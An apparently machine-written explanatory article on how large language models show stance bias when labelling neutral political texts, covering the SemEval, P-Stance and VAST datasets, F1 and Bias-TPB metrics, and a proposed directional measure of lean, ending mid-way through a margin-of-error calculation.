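# Stance bias in large language models: leaning toward political targets on neutral text

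## Stance detection and what counts as neutral text

Stance detection is the task of deciding from a text whether its author is in favor of, against or neutral toward a target, which may be a person, an organization, a policy, a movement or a claim. The analyst chooses the target beforehand, and the text need not mention it. A large language model does the task from a prompt that contains the text, the name of the target and the labels to choose from. Its answers may show stance bias, a systematic tendency to choose certain labels for reasons other than what the text says. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 and uses the term target preference bias for a tendency that changes with the target. A model with this bias might report support for one politician and opposition to another in texts that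 express neither.

Stance differs from sentiment, which is the positive or negative tone of the language. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, give the example "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup." The tone is admiring, but if the target is Donald Trump, the stance is against. Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, found that writers of newspaper comments often expressed opposition in positive words; only 41% of the comments opposing their topic had more negative words than positive ones. Text that takes no side can also have a positive or negative tone. In the training portion of the tweets that Mohammad and colleagues labelled for both stance and sentiment, 26.3% took no discernible side on the target, but only 6.5% lacked a clearly positive or clearly negative tone. At least three quarters of the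 no-stance tweets therefore had a clear tone, and a model that infers stance from tone will find a stance in them.

A biased reading of someone else's text also differs from the political opinions a model gives when asked. Researchers measure those opinions with questionnaires, and the results depend on the questions and how they are framed. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put 75 policy questions from a Swiss voting guide to 66 models and compared the answers with those of elected politicians. On actual referendum proposals, the models moved away from the left and came closest to the parties of the center. In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), GPT-3.5 gave opposite answers to two differently framed statements about government assistance. These tests involve no text by another person and no human label to check the answer against. *Navigating the digital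 spectrum* (2026) measures a model's position on the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire, separately from its performance as a classifier. A model's opinions may be a cause of stance bias, but showing this requires separate evidence, because a model could give left-leaning answers and still label tweets evenly.

### What the neutral label covers

Datasets name the third label "neutral," "none" or "neither," and use it for different things. A few texts show that the author has a balanced view, such as this example from *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016): "Hillary Clinton has some strengths and some weaknesses." Far more often, the text doesn't reveal the author's view, which may well be strong.

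Some texts have nothing to do with the target. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge*, label these "irrelevant," such as an argument for tariffs when the target is "Support Ukraine's victory," and reserve "neutral" for texts that criticize or endorse both sides. *Mawqif-XT* (2026), a dataset of Arabic tweets, uses "none" both for irrelevant texts and for those without evidence of a stance. In *TruthStance* (2026), which covers conversations on the platform Truth Social, the neutral label also covers vague, purely expressive and promotional replies.

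Datasets disagree most about how to label plain reporting. The prompt in *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (2025) defines a neutral article as one with an objective tone and quotations from both camps, and *B-CARE* (2026) labels the presentation of factual information "none." But Mohammad and colleagues told their annotators to choose favor or against when a tweet only echoed somebody else's stance in a news story, a quotation or a retweet, even if the author's own view was unknown. A tweet that repeats a senator's attack on Clinton without comment is against Clinton under their rules, but neutral under a rule that considers only the author's position. The same answer from a model would therefore be correct in one dataset and look like bias in another.

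People also disagree about whether a faint hint amounts to a stance. In *Mawqif-XT*, 66% of the disagreements between annotators were between "none" and either "favor" or "against", while disagreements between "favor" and "against" were less frequent. Some apparent model errors on neutral text therefore reflect human uncertainty about where a stance begins. But this uncertainty would not push labels toward support for one politician and opposition to another unless the texts about the two also differed.

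### Three datasets

Most studies of stance bias draw on one or more of three English datasets, whose neutral items have little in common.

For SemEval-2016 Task 6, a public competition, Mohammad and colleagues labelled 4,870 tweets for stance toward six targets: atheism, the claim that climate change is a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton, the legalization of abortion, and Donald Trump. They first gathered over two million tweets with hashtags that were friendly (#Hillary4President), hostile (#HillNo) or noncommittal (#Hillary2016). They kept the tweets that ended with the hashtag, removed it so that it would not reveal the stance, and sampled equally from the three kinds. At least eight crowd workers judged whether each tweet's author supported the target, opposed it or was neutral toward it, or whether the tweet held no clue. Workers could choose "neutral" only if they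 saw positive evidence of neutrality. Fewer than 1% of the tweets were labelled neutral, so the organizers merged them with the "no clue" tweets into one class, "neither," which makes up about 26% of the Clinton tweets and 37% of the Trump tweets. They also set aside every tweet on which fewer than 60% of the workers agreed, which removed much of the ambiguity described above.

Once its hashtag is trimmed, a tweet that ended in #HillNo may express no stance. Its gold label, the human label against which researchers score a model, is then "neither," even though the tweet's author opposed Clinton. This matters for the study of bias because a model that guesses the author's side from some leftover cue can guess correctly and still mislabel the text.

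P-Stance is larger and purely political. Li, Sosea and colleagues (2021), in *P-Stance*, collected tweets during the 2020 US presidential campaign and had three crowd workers label each of 30,000 tweets, 10,000 each about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders, as "favor," "against," "none" or "I don't know." The workers had difficulty agreeing on "none." Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.60 with that label and 0.81 without it, and the team removed the label. The release therefore contains no neutral tweets. The paper's favor and against counts (7,953 for Trump, 7,296 for Biden and 6,325 for Sanders) add up to 21,574, the same total given in the public repository of *P-Stance* (2021). Some later descriptions, including *A Survey of Stance Detection on Social Media* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2024), wrongly list P-Stance with three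 classes. Researchers can use the released files to measure bias in how a model confuses support with opposition, but not whether it reads a stance into neutral text.

VAST, short for Varied Stance Topics, has the opposite problem. Allaway and McKeown built it from reader comments in a *New York Times* debate section, and its 23,525 examples cover 5,634 topics, from charter schools to a Palestinian state. Their crowd workers produced only 350 neutral examples. To get more, Allaway and McKeown took the 8,010 examples whose topics came from the source material or from a worker's correction, and gave each comment a one-in-two chance of being paired with a different topic, drawn at random from the whole dataset. The new topic could not share any words with the topics already attached to the comment. This produced 3,984 more neutral examples, so more than nine in ten neutral items in VAST are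 artificial. One of them pairs a comment on marijuana and prescription drugs with the topic "israel." *OpenStance* (2022), which reuses the dataset, also describes the neutral topics as randomly picked.

These pairs test whether a model notices that a comment is off topic, but they reveal little about whether it will refrain from finding a stance in a text that does discuss the target. Allaway and McKeown acknowledge that neutral examples from real annotators are harder, and cite a comment about women's colleges that takes no side on them. The word check is also imperfect, since a random topic can relate to a comment without sharing any words with it. The human labels have a related weakness. When the topic they were given was too general or made no sense, workers tended to choose a stance anyway, and corrected the topic only 30% of the time.

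### Recall, F1 and the place of neutral text in the score

Recall is the share of texts with a given gold label that the model labels correctly. Precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that match the gold label. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. Suppose a model labels 100 tweets about a politician as follows.

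| Gold label | Answered favor | Answered against | Answered neutral | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor (30 tweets) | 24 | 0 | 6 | 0.80 |
| Against (40 tweets) | 0 | 32 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Neutral (30 tweets) | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0.50 |

The model answered "favor" 39 times and was right 24 times, which gives a precision of 0.62 and an F1 of 0.70. For "against", precision is 1.0 and F1 is 0.89. For "neutral", F1 is 0.51, the lowest of the three.

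The usual score for SemEval and P-Stance averages the F1 scores for "favor" and "against" only. Mohammad and colleagues used it for SemEval because most tweets picked at random reveal no stance toward a chosen target, so a system that always answered "neither" would score very well on simple accuracy. They note that the score still partly reflects neutral text, because each neutral tweet wrongly labeled "favor" lowers that label's precision. In the example, the fifteen errors of this kind lower the average from 0.89 to 0.79.

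The score doesn't show the direction of the errors. If a second model also made fifteen errors, but seven were toward "favor" and eight toward "against," its average would still be 0.79, although the first model leans toward the politician and the second does not. A model can even score well while getting every neutral text wrong. In the SemEval competition, a rule that labeled every tweet "favor" or "against," whichever was more common for its target, and so never answered "neither," scored 65.2 out of 100 across the five main targets, compared with 67.8 for the winning team.

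VAST's score averages F1 over all three labels, so it directly includes performance on neutral text, though most of that text is artificial. The model in the table would score 0.70 under that rule, so VAST and SemEval scores cannot be compared. To detect a lean, researchers need each label's recall for each target and the direction of the errors. Li and colleagues base RStd, their measure of stance bias, on recall because it is less sensitive to differences in how many texts carry each label.

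### Who uses the labels

Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection*, list misinformation research, election monitoring, public health and content moderation among the applications of stance detection. Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, note that computational social scientists use stance labels to study opinion on major events. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) reports that political scientists have adopted language models as a cheap replacement for human coders but have paid less attention to how the models' known biases affect the labels.

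These users usually want a proportion or a comparison between groups rather than the stance of a single tweet, so the pattern of the errors can matter more than their number. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which pushes labels in no consistent direction, from systematic error, which distorts them predictably. For example, two politicians might each have 1,000 posts about them: 400 in favor, 400 against and 200 neutral. A model labels every opinionated post correctly, but labels the neutral posts as favorable to one politician and hostile to the other. It is 80% accurate for both, but it reports 60% support for the first and 40% for the second, when the true figure is 40% for both. If it had instead split each politician's neutral posts evenly between favorable and hostile, it would have made the same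 number of errors but reported equal support.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows the same effect in a statistical analysis of a simulated drug trial. Three simulated annotators labelled harmful events, and the true effect of treatment was 1.0. Labels with random errors shrank the estimate to about 0.62. Labels from an annotator who had higher overall accuracy, but missed events mainly among the treated patients, shrank it to 0.37. When comparing politicians, the target's name corresponds to the treatment group, so a higher overall score doesn't guarantee a sound comparison.

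## The first evidence from ChatGPT on neutral tweets

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on its GPT-3.5 models, on November 30, 2022, and within a month researchers were testing it on stance detection. Researchers at the time usually trained a classifier on labelled texts. In *How would Stance Detection Techniques Evolve after the Launch of ChatGPT?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2022) instead asked the chatbot for each tweet's stance. On SemEval tweets, it outscored classifiers trained on the same targets for Hillary Clinton and the feminist movement, but not for the legalization of abortion. In a follow-up, *Investigating Chain-of-thought with ChatGPT for Stance Detection on Social Media*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2023) attributed the abortion result to a bias that showed in how ChatGPT handled neutral tweets.

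### The direct question and the worked example

The direct question prompt, or DQA, opens with "What is the attitude of the sentence," followed by the tweet, then "to the target" and the target's name. It ends with an instruction to select from "favor, against or neutral." In one example, the writer wants young American women "to be able to be proud of the 1st woman president." The tweet doesn't name Clinton, but ChatGPT correctly answered that it favors her. For P-Stance, which has no neutral tweets, the prompt offered only "favor" and "against." Aiyappa, An and colleagues confirmed this by email with the 2022 team (*Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, 2023).

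The prompt doesn't define its labels, and "neutral" is a poor name for SemEval's "neither" class. Almost all the tweets in that class give no clue to the author's view, so a model that took "neutral" to mean a balanced opinion would have no suitable label for them. ChatGPT sometimes gave no label and explained that the sentence did not mention the target. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues treated such tweets as flawed data, although many would belong in "neither," and they did not report how many there were or how they scored them.

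Step-by-step question answering, or StSQA, adds a worked example in two stages:

1. The researchers put the direct question about one example tweet to ChatGPT and obtain an explanation of its answer. The question and the explained answer form a pair.
2. They place this pair in the prompt ahead of the question about a new tweet. The model then has a pattern of explained reasoning to follow when it chooses a label.

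The method needs no training and only one example. But ChatGPT writes the explanation, so a slanted reading of the example tweet would enter every later prompt unless the researchers noticed it. The choice of example also affected the results. Zhang and colleagues tried one to five pairs on the abortion tweets and found that using several could lower performance. Explanations of a tweet's overall meaning worked better than ones that pointed to particular words.

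Neither prompt makes the model consider whether the text takes a side. Some later methods do. Huang and colleagues, for example, have the model argue for each of four labels, including "neutral" and "irrelevant," and then look for flaws in each argument.

### The abortion tweets

According to Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT "inherently supports" the legalization of abortion and therefore classified too many neutral tweets as supportive. *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Open-Sourced Large Language Models for Stance Classification* (2023) includes a neutral tweet on this target among its prompt examples: "That lady needs help, mental illness is a serious issue." The tweet expresses no view on abortion law, but a model with the bias Zhang and colleagues describe might still label it "favor."

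They do not report how many neutral tweets ChatGPT mislabelled, its recall for the neutral label or a breakdown of its errors. They also did not test ChatGPT's own opinion on abortion. As support, they give its overall scores on the abortion target and compare them with those of classifiers trained on labelled abortion tweets. The strongest of these classifiers was TPDG, a neural network that represents the grammatical links between words as a graph.

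| Method | Average F1 for "favor" and "against" | Score printed as macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DQA | 59.3 | 58.2 |
| StSQA | 61.5 | 61.8 |
| BERT classifier | 66.3 | 64.0 |
| TPDG | not given | 74.7 |

The scores of 59.3 for DQA and 61.5 for StSQA use the standard SemEval metric, which leaves out the F1 for the neutral label. TPDG's 74.7 is in the other column, where ChatGPT scores 58.2 with DQA and 61.8 with StSQA, or 16.5 and 12.9 points lower.

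It is unclear what the macro-F1 column measures. Aiyappa and colleagues read it as micro-F1, which pools the counts for "favor" and "against" before computing a single score, so the more common label weighs more. The P-Stance results fit that reading better than the label "macro-F1." P-Stance has only two labels, so a macro average over all labels would equal the average for "favor" and "against," but the two columns give DQA 82.8 and 83.2 on Trump. TPDG's developers averaged F1 over "favor" and "against," so their 74.7 on abortion may belong in the first column. TPDG leads the ChatGPT prompts by roughly 13 to 17 points whichever column is right, but its score comes from ten-fold cross-validation on all 933 abortion tweets, so the tests were not identical.

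The contrast with other targets is better evidence of a problem specific to abortion. DQA beat all nine trained classifiers, including TPDG, on feminism and on Clinton, but on abortion it beat only two of the eight for which the standard score is available. A target can also be hard for reasons other than bias. PT-HCL, the best of the classifiers trained only on other targets, also scored lower on abortion (50.9) than on feminism (54.6) or Clinton (54.5). ChatGPT's drop was much larger, from 69.0 on feminism and 78.0 on Clinton to 59.3 on abortion. Unfamiliarity with the target might explain part of that drop, but probably not all of it.

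Even so, mislabelled neutral tweets cannot account for most of the low score. The figures in Li and colleagues' P-Stance paper work out to 46 tweets in favor, 189 against and 45 with no stance in SemEval's abortion test set. If ChatGPT had labelled all 45 no-stance tweets "favor" and made no other mistake, its precision for "favor" would be 46/91, or 51%, and its recall 100%, which gives an F1 of 67. The F1 for "against" would be 100, and the average about 84. The actual score was 59.3, so ChatGPT must also have mislabelled many tweets that did express a stance. The published scores are consistent with two explanations. ChatGPT may often have taken opposition to legalization for support, which would be a stronger form of the same bias. Or it may have failed to recognize support, or called opinionated tweets neutral, which would need a different explanation.

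StSQA raised the standard score by 2.2 points, a change that relabelling about a dozen of the 280 test tweets could produce. Scores varied more between versions of ChatGPT. Aiyappa and colleagues asked two later releases the same direct question and obtained 68.3 on abortion from the January 30, 2023 version and 61.7 from the February 13 version. Their procedure also changed, from entering several tweets by hand in each chat in January to using a program that opened a new chat for every tweet in February. Abortion had the lowest score of the three targets both times, which suggests that the weakness was not specific to one release.

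Aiyappa and colleagues were mainly concerned about leakage. OpenAI updated ChatGPT partly on what users typed, so test tweets that researchers entered in December could have been used to train later versions. Leakage would tend to raise scores, so it poorly explains a low one, but it makes comparisons between versions unreliable. It is also somewhat uncertain which release produced the score of 59.3. Aiyappa and colleagues assumed it was one of the first two, but a note in the revised 2022 paper attributes its results to GPT-3.5-0301, a version from March 2023. Researchers could not settle these questions by rerunning the old versions. OpenAI had already withdrawn the January release when Aiyappa and colleagues decided to add P-Stance to their test.

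Zhang and colleagues add that the bias also appears in VAST, again without giving a breakdown. On VAST, DQA scored 62.3 and StSQA 68.9, compared with 71.6 for the best trained classifier. Most neutral items in VAST are comments paired with a random topic, so errors on them would mean that ChatGPT found a stance on the topic in a comment about something else. ChatGPT would then have failed to recognize that the comment was irrelevant, which could happen without any preference among targets.

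### Neutral tweets about Trump, Biden and Sanders

The follow-up came from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DEEM*, a paper named after its method, in which a model discusses a tweet as several experts before choosing a label. They compared predictions on P-Stance tweets labelled "neutral." Their baseline was BERTweet, a small language model pre-trained on tweets and then trained further for stance detection. These are all their results:

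| Target | BERTweet | DQA | StSQA | DEEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 47.6 | 43.9 | 54.5 | 60.9 |
| Biden | 53.6 | 45.7 | 55.1 | 64.8 |
| Sanders | 53.6 | 45.2 | 53.6 | 67.6 |
| Average | 51.6 | 44.9 | 54.4 | 64.4 |

Wang and colleagues note that DQA and StSQA "sometimes fall below or match" BERTweet. They conclude that large models carry some stance bias, and cite the 2023 paper as evidence that it appears under both direct prompting and chain-of-thought reasoning. But only DQA falls below BERTweet, and it does so for all three politicians. StSQA is 6.9 points ahead on Trump, 1.5 ahead on Biden and level on Sanders. It also improves on DQA by 8.4 to 10.6 points, a far larger gain than on the abortion tweets. These results weaken the claim that reasoning leaves the bias in place. StSQA still makes many errors, scoring only 54.4, and because it adds both an example and reasoning, the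 table does not isolate the effect of either.

BERTweet is also an uncertain standard for judging bias. It was trained on the task and still averages only 51.6, which suggests that these tweets are difficult or their labels unreliable. A language model could score just as low because it misses context or applies a different threshold for what counts as a stance.

Wang and colleagues do not name the metric for this table. The most natural reading is the share of neutral tweets labelled correctly, which is recall for the neutral label. DQA would then have reported a stance, or given no usable answer, on about 55% of the tweets. The numbers could instead be F1 scores for the neutral label on the same set. Precision would then be 1, so DQA's F1 of 44.9 would correspond to a recall of only about 29%, or an error rate of about 71%. The ranking of the methods would be the same under both readings.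 The metric cannot be the paper's main one, the average F1 for "favor" and "against," because neither answer can be correct in a set of only neutral tweets and every method would score zero.

On either reading, the scores don't measure the direction of the errors. DQA's three results are within 1.8 points of one another, so ChatGPT did about equally badly on neutral tweets about each politician. Its errors might have been split evenly between hostile and friendly for all three, or it might have called most of the misread Trump tweets hostile and most of the misread Sanders tweets friendly, which would be a clear target preference. DEEM has the best average but a wider spread, from 60.9 on Trump to 67.6 on Sanders, so a higher score on neutral text doesn't necessarily mean more equal treatment.

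Wang and colleagues also do not identify the source of their neutral tweets, either in the paper or on the front page of their released code. The tweets must come from outside the two-label release of P-Stance, because the training and test counts in the paper match that release exactly. They may be among the 8,426 tweets that Li and colleagues had labelled for P-Stance but left out of the release, some of which annotators had marked "none." If so, the test relies on labels that the dataset's own creators considered too unreliable to keep. Wang and colleagues do not report the number of neutral tweets either, so readers cannot judge whether a difference such as StSQA's 1.5 points on Biden exceeds chance.

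DQA may not have offered ChatGPT "neutral" as an option. Wang and colleagues quote its template with only "favor" and "against," the two options that the 2022 team used for P-Stance. If they kept that wording for this test, DQA's 44.9 measures how often ChatGPT gave an answer that the prompt had not offered. Its failures would then come from following the prompt at least as much as from bias. A version of StSQA that mentioned "neutral" anywhere, in its options or its examples, would have an advantage unrelated to reasoning. BERTweet's score raises a similar question, since a classifier trained only on the two-label release could never answer "neutral." Either Wang and colleagues trained it on other data or they obtained its score in a way they did not describe.

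The paper also used two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, but does not specify which one produced the results on neutral tweets. The choice could matter a great deal, since on tweets that did express a stance toward Trump, DQA scored 73.0 with the older model and 83.2 with the newer one.

### From a policy to politicians

Wang and colleagues present their result as corroborating the earlier finding, but the two concern different kinds of target. For legalizing abortion, a policy, the model reportedly erred toward support, but no count of the errors is given. For the politicians Trump, Biden and Sanders, the errors are scored, but their direction is not reported. A model could lean toward a policy and still treat rival candidates evenly, or lean toward a candidate for reasons unrelated to policy, such as how often its training texts praise that person. The abortion tweets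 alone therefore give little reason to expect a particular lean toward any of the three politicians.

SemEval offered a way to connect the two findings. Its test set contains 78 Clinton tweets and 260 Trump tweets labelled as having no stance through a documented process, and both teams ran DQA and StSQA on those targets. However, they published only the average F1 for "favor" and "against." Counting how many of the 338 tweets ChatGPT labelled "favor" and how many "against" for each candidate would have shown whether its errors on neutral text differed in direction between the candidates.

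## How a lean toward a target is measured

The best-known attempt to measure target preference bias is Bias-TPB, from a study of GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 that Li and colleagues published at the NAACL computational linguistics conference in April 2025. They calculate it from the recall of each stance label.

### RStd and Bias-TPB

The calculation starts with one target and its K stance labels. The recalls for those labels are r₁ to r_K, and r̄ is their mean. RStd is the standard deviation of the recalls:

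RStd = √{[(r₁ − r̄)² + (r₂ − r̄)² + … + (r_K − r̄)²] / K}

Bias-TPB is the average of RStd over the T targets in a dataset:

Bias-TPB = (RStd₁ + RStd₂ + … + RStd_T) / T

Both are in percentage points here. RStd is zero when a model recognizes every label equally well and grows as the recalls move apart.

A simple count of a model's answers reflects the stances in the texts as well as any lean in the model. In the SemEval test set, Mohammad and colleagues labelled 58.3% of the Clinton tweets "against" and 15.3% "favor." A model that made no mistakes would answer "against" nearly four times as often as "favor," but its recall would be 100% for every label, so its RStd (the standard deviation of recall across labels) would be zero.

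Counts can also be right when many of the individual labels are wrong. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, to label hate speech in 500 tweets. It labeled 43.0% of them as hateful, which matched the true share. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the others, about 68 errors of each kind.

RStd comes from research on multiple-choice tests, where models tend to prefer certain option letters. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave 1,000 questions to LLaMA-30B, with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Zheng and colleagues note that measuring bias by recall assumes the correct answers are placed at random, and *Look at the Text* (2024) repeats this when it adds an entropy measure. Random placement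 makes the questions answered by each letter equally hard on average, so a large difference in recall must come from the letter.

Stance labels don't meet this condition because researchers can't shuffle stances among tweets. A neutral tweet may also be harder to classify than a hostile one, as P-Stance's annotators found, so a high RStd can reflect unequal difficulty rather than a lean.

Li and colleagues checked whether unequal numbers of texts per label distorted their results. They used Bias-SSC, a related measure that averages RStd over texts with positive, neutral and negative sentiment instead of over targets. For GPT-3.5 on SemEval, Bias-SSC was 27.13 on the full data and 27.34 on a sample with equal numbers of "favor," "against" and "none" tweets in each sentiment group. The two figures were bound to be close, because randomly sampling tweets with a given label doesn't change the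 expected recall for that label, whatever the sample size. The check confirms that RStd resists label imbalance, but it could not have shown that some labels are harder than others.

Li and colleagues report drawing 200 tweets for each combination of label and sentiment. But by their own percentages, SemEval has only about 97 "favor," 144 "none" and 71 "against" tweets with neutral sentiment, so they must have repeated some tweets or used fewer than 200 for these combinations.

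### Results for each target

The plain task prompt defines stance detection in one sentence, gives the text, and asks the model to choose "favor," "against" or "neutral" toward the target. These are the RStd values that Li and colleagues obtained with it:

| Dataset and target | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| P-Stance: Joe Biden | 0.53 | 2.69 |
| P-Stance: Bernie Sanders | 4.82 | 8.79 |
| P-Stance: Donald Trump | 10.94 | 15.79 |
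| **P-Stance average (Bias-TPB)** | 5.43 | 9.09 |
| SemEval: Hillary Clinton | 28.68 | 11.59 |
| SemEval: feminist movement | 24.21 | 24.41 |
| SemEval: legalization of abortion | 26.98 | 6.84 |
| SemEval: atheism | 5.81 | 15.12 |
| SemEval: climate change is a real concern | 27.52 | 29.98 |
| **SemEval average (Bias-TPB)** | 22.64 | 17.59 |

P-Stance has two gold labels, "favor" and "against", so RStd is half the gap between their recalls. GPT-3.5's recalls for the two labels were about 1 point apart for Biden, 10 for Sanders and 22 for Trump. LLaMA-2's gaps put the three politicians in the same order. But a gap of a given size produces the same RStd whether the model more often misses support for Trump or opposition to him.

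P-Stance has no neutral tweets, so its figures don't show how a model treats neutral text. The prompt still allowed the answer "neutral," which is wrong for every tweet in the dataset. Part of the Trump gap may therefore come from opinionated tweets that the model called neutral, rather than from confusion between support and opposition.

Tone could also contribute to a difference in recall. One pro-Trump tweet in the paper tells Trump's critics that voters see through their "coordinated stupid attacks," and a model labelled it "against" because of the insulting language. If Trump's supporters wrote more angrily than Biden's, even a model with no preference would have different recall for the two politicians.

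SemEval has three labels, so the gap between the best and worst recall is always between 2.1 and 2.5 times RStd. For Clinton, GPT-3.5's best and worst recalls were therefore 61 to 70 points apart. The table doesn't show which label had the worst recall, but the F1 scores suggest it was "neutral." Li and colleagues give two F1 scores for GPT-3.5 on Clinton with this prompt. The first, 73.33, is the usual average for "favor" and "against." The second, 61.97, appears to average all three labels. If so, the F1 for "neutral" was 3 × 61.97 − 2 × 73.33, or about 39. The same calculation gives 39 for feminism, 36 for abortion, 36 for climate change and 32 for atheism.

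GPT-3.5 therefore seems to have done poorly on the neutral label for all five targets. It may have read stances into neutral tweets, called opinionated tweets neutral, or both.

A model can have a low RStd and still classify stance poorly. GPT-3.5 has by far its lowest RStd on atheism, but also its lowest F1, 27.54. Random guessing among the three labels would give an F1 of about 28 on the atheism test set and an RStd close to zero.

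The climate change test set contains only 11 tweets labelled "against," so one more mistake on them lowers the recall for that label by 9 points. RStd is never negative, so chance differences between recalls push it up. If a model's true recall were 70% for every label, chance alone would typically produce an RStd of around 7 on this test set.

For VAST, which has thousands of topics, Li and colleagues calculated one RStd for the whole dataset and reported it as Bias-TPB. Because this value is not calculated separately for each target, it cannot be evidence of a preference among targets. GPT-3.5's value was 28.44. LLaMA-2's appears as 7.76 in two tables and as 17.76 in a third.

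### Unequal recall without a preference

Bias-TPB can be large even when a model doesn't favor one target over another. Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of the favorable texts about a politician, 90% of the hostile ones and 30% of the neutral ones. The mean recall is 70%, and the recalls differ from it by 20, 20 and −40 points. The squares of these differences average 800, so Bias-TPB is the square root of 800, or 28.3.

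The formula doesn't include how the model labeled the other 70% of the neutral texts. RStd is 28.3 whether the model called all of them "favor" or split them evenly between "favor" and "against," so, like F1, it doesn't show a lean.

Now suppose the model has the same three recalls and makes the same mistakes for every politician in the dataset. Bias-TPB is an average of identical numbers, so it is also 28.3. The model would have a high score for target preference bias while treating every target alike.

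### The correlation with F1

Li and colleagues also compared their bias measures with F1 across 97 groups of results. The Pearson correlation between Bias-TPB and F1 was −0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1. They conclude that larger bias tends to lead to poorer stance detection.

But F1 and RStd are both calculated from the same mistakes. When a model mislabels many texts of one kind, F1 falls and the recalls usually become more unequal. High accuracy also limits how large RStd can be. If the three recalls average 95%, RStd can be at most 7.1, with recalls of 100, 100 and 85. If they average 70%, it could reach 42.4, with recalls of 100, 100 and 10. A negative correlation between F1 and RStd is therefore likely even among models that don't prefer any target.

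Part of the correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between the datasets. On P-Stance, both models have F1 scores of about 80 and low Bias-TPB. SemEval and VAST, which include neutral texts, generally have lower F1 scores and higher Bias-TPB. The 97 groups are also not independent. Some are averages of others, and the table meant to show the effect of removing parts of the correction method on P-Stance repeats the SemEval results.

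Within one dataset, the relationship can even reverse. With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5's RStd and F1 have a correlation of +0.99 across the five SemEval targets. Atheism, where both values are very low, accounts for most of this correlation, and five targets are too few to support a general rule. But the result shows that a model can have similar recalls across labels and still perform poorly.

To show that bias causes errors, researchers would have to measure the two separately. They could, for example, measure the lean on neutral texts and test whether it predicts F1 on texts that express a stance.

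### A measure with a direction

For the question of whether a model leans toward a politician on neutral text, a suitable measure uses only neutral texts and keeps the direction of each error. For each target:

lean = share of neutral texts labelled "favor" − share of neutral texts labelled "against"

The lean is +100 points if the model labels every neutral text "favor," −100 if it labels every one "against," and 0 if the two errors balance. Target preference is the difference between the leans for two targets. A model that is equally biased toward labeling neutral tweets "against" for every politician has a negative lean for each one, but a target preference of zero between any two.

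The table below compares this measure with Bias-TPB for four imaginary models, each tested on 100 neutral texts about politician A and 100 about politician B. The first three have the recalls from the example above, and the fourth has a recall of 70% for every label.

| Wrong labels for A | Wrong labels for B | Bias-TPB | Lean for A | Lean for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 favor, 35 against | 35 favor, 35 against | 28.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
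| 70 favor | 70 favor | 28.3 | +70 | +70 | 0 |
| 70 favor | 70 against | 28.3 | +70 | −70 | 140 |
| 30 favor | 30 against | 0 | +30 | −30 | 60 |

Bias-TPB is the same for the first three models, although only the third favours one politician. It is zero for the fourth, which clearly favours one. The lean can also miss errors, since it is zero for the first model, which mislabels 70% of the neutral texts. Researchers should therefore publish the two error shares as well as the difference between them.

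Some recent studies use measures that show the direction of a bias. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, subtract the recall for one group of texts from the recall for another, separately for "favor" and "against." Their groups differ in dialect or reading difficulty, but the same subtraction would work for groups of texts about different targets. On P-Stance, it would show whether GPT-3.5 recognizes support for Trump less often than support for Biden, which RStd does not show. Their prompt allowed only "favor" and "against," so their results don't cover neutral text.

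In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) asked four models whether news articles were left-leaning, right-leaning or centrist, and compared the number of rightward and leftward errors. All four made more rightward errors on election news, while Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini made more leftward errors on news about race. A model's lean can thus change with the topic, and an average over topics could hide it.

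As they describe it, their definition of direction counts a right-leaning article labelled "center" as a leftward error, but doesn't count a left-leaning article labelled "center" as a rightward one. A model that called every article "center" would therefore appear to lean left. This problem doesn't arise for neutral texts, because the only possible wrong labels are "favor" and "against."

Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, subtract recall from precision for each label. A negative result means that the model uses the label too often. In the first section's table of 100 tweets, "favor" had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.80, so the result is −0.18. This measure is useful for detecting overuse, but the result would be the same if the model had assigned the extra "favor" labels to hostile tweets instead of neutral ones.

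Tai and Li then read five to ten documents for each major type of error to decide whether the model, the coding rules or the human label is at fault. Researchers who find a lean need to do the same, because datasets differ on how to label a tweet that only repeats someone else's attack. If many tweets about one politician only repeat attacks, the choice of labeling rule could create or remove a lean.

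### How many neutral texts it takes

The lean has the same form as one candidate's lead over another in a poll, since both are differences between two shares of one sample. Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, give the 95% margin of error for such a lead. With f for the share of neutral texts labelled "favor," a for the share labelled "against" and n for the number of neutral texts:

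variance = f + a − (f − a)²

margin = 1.96 × √(variance / n)

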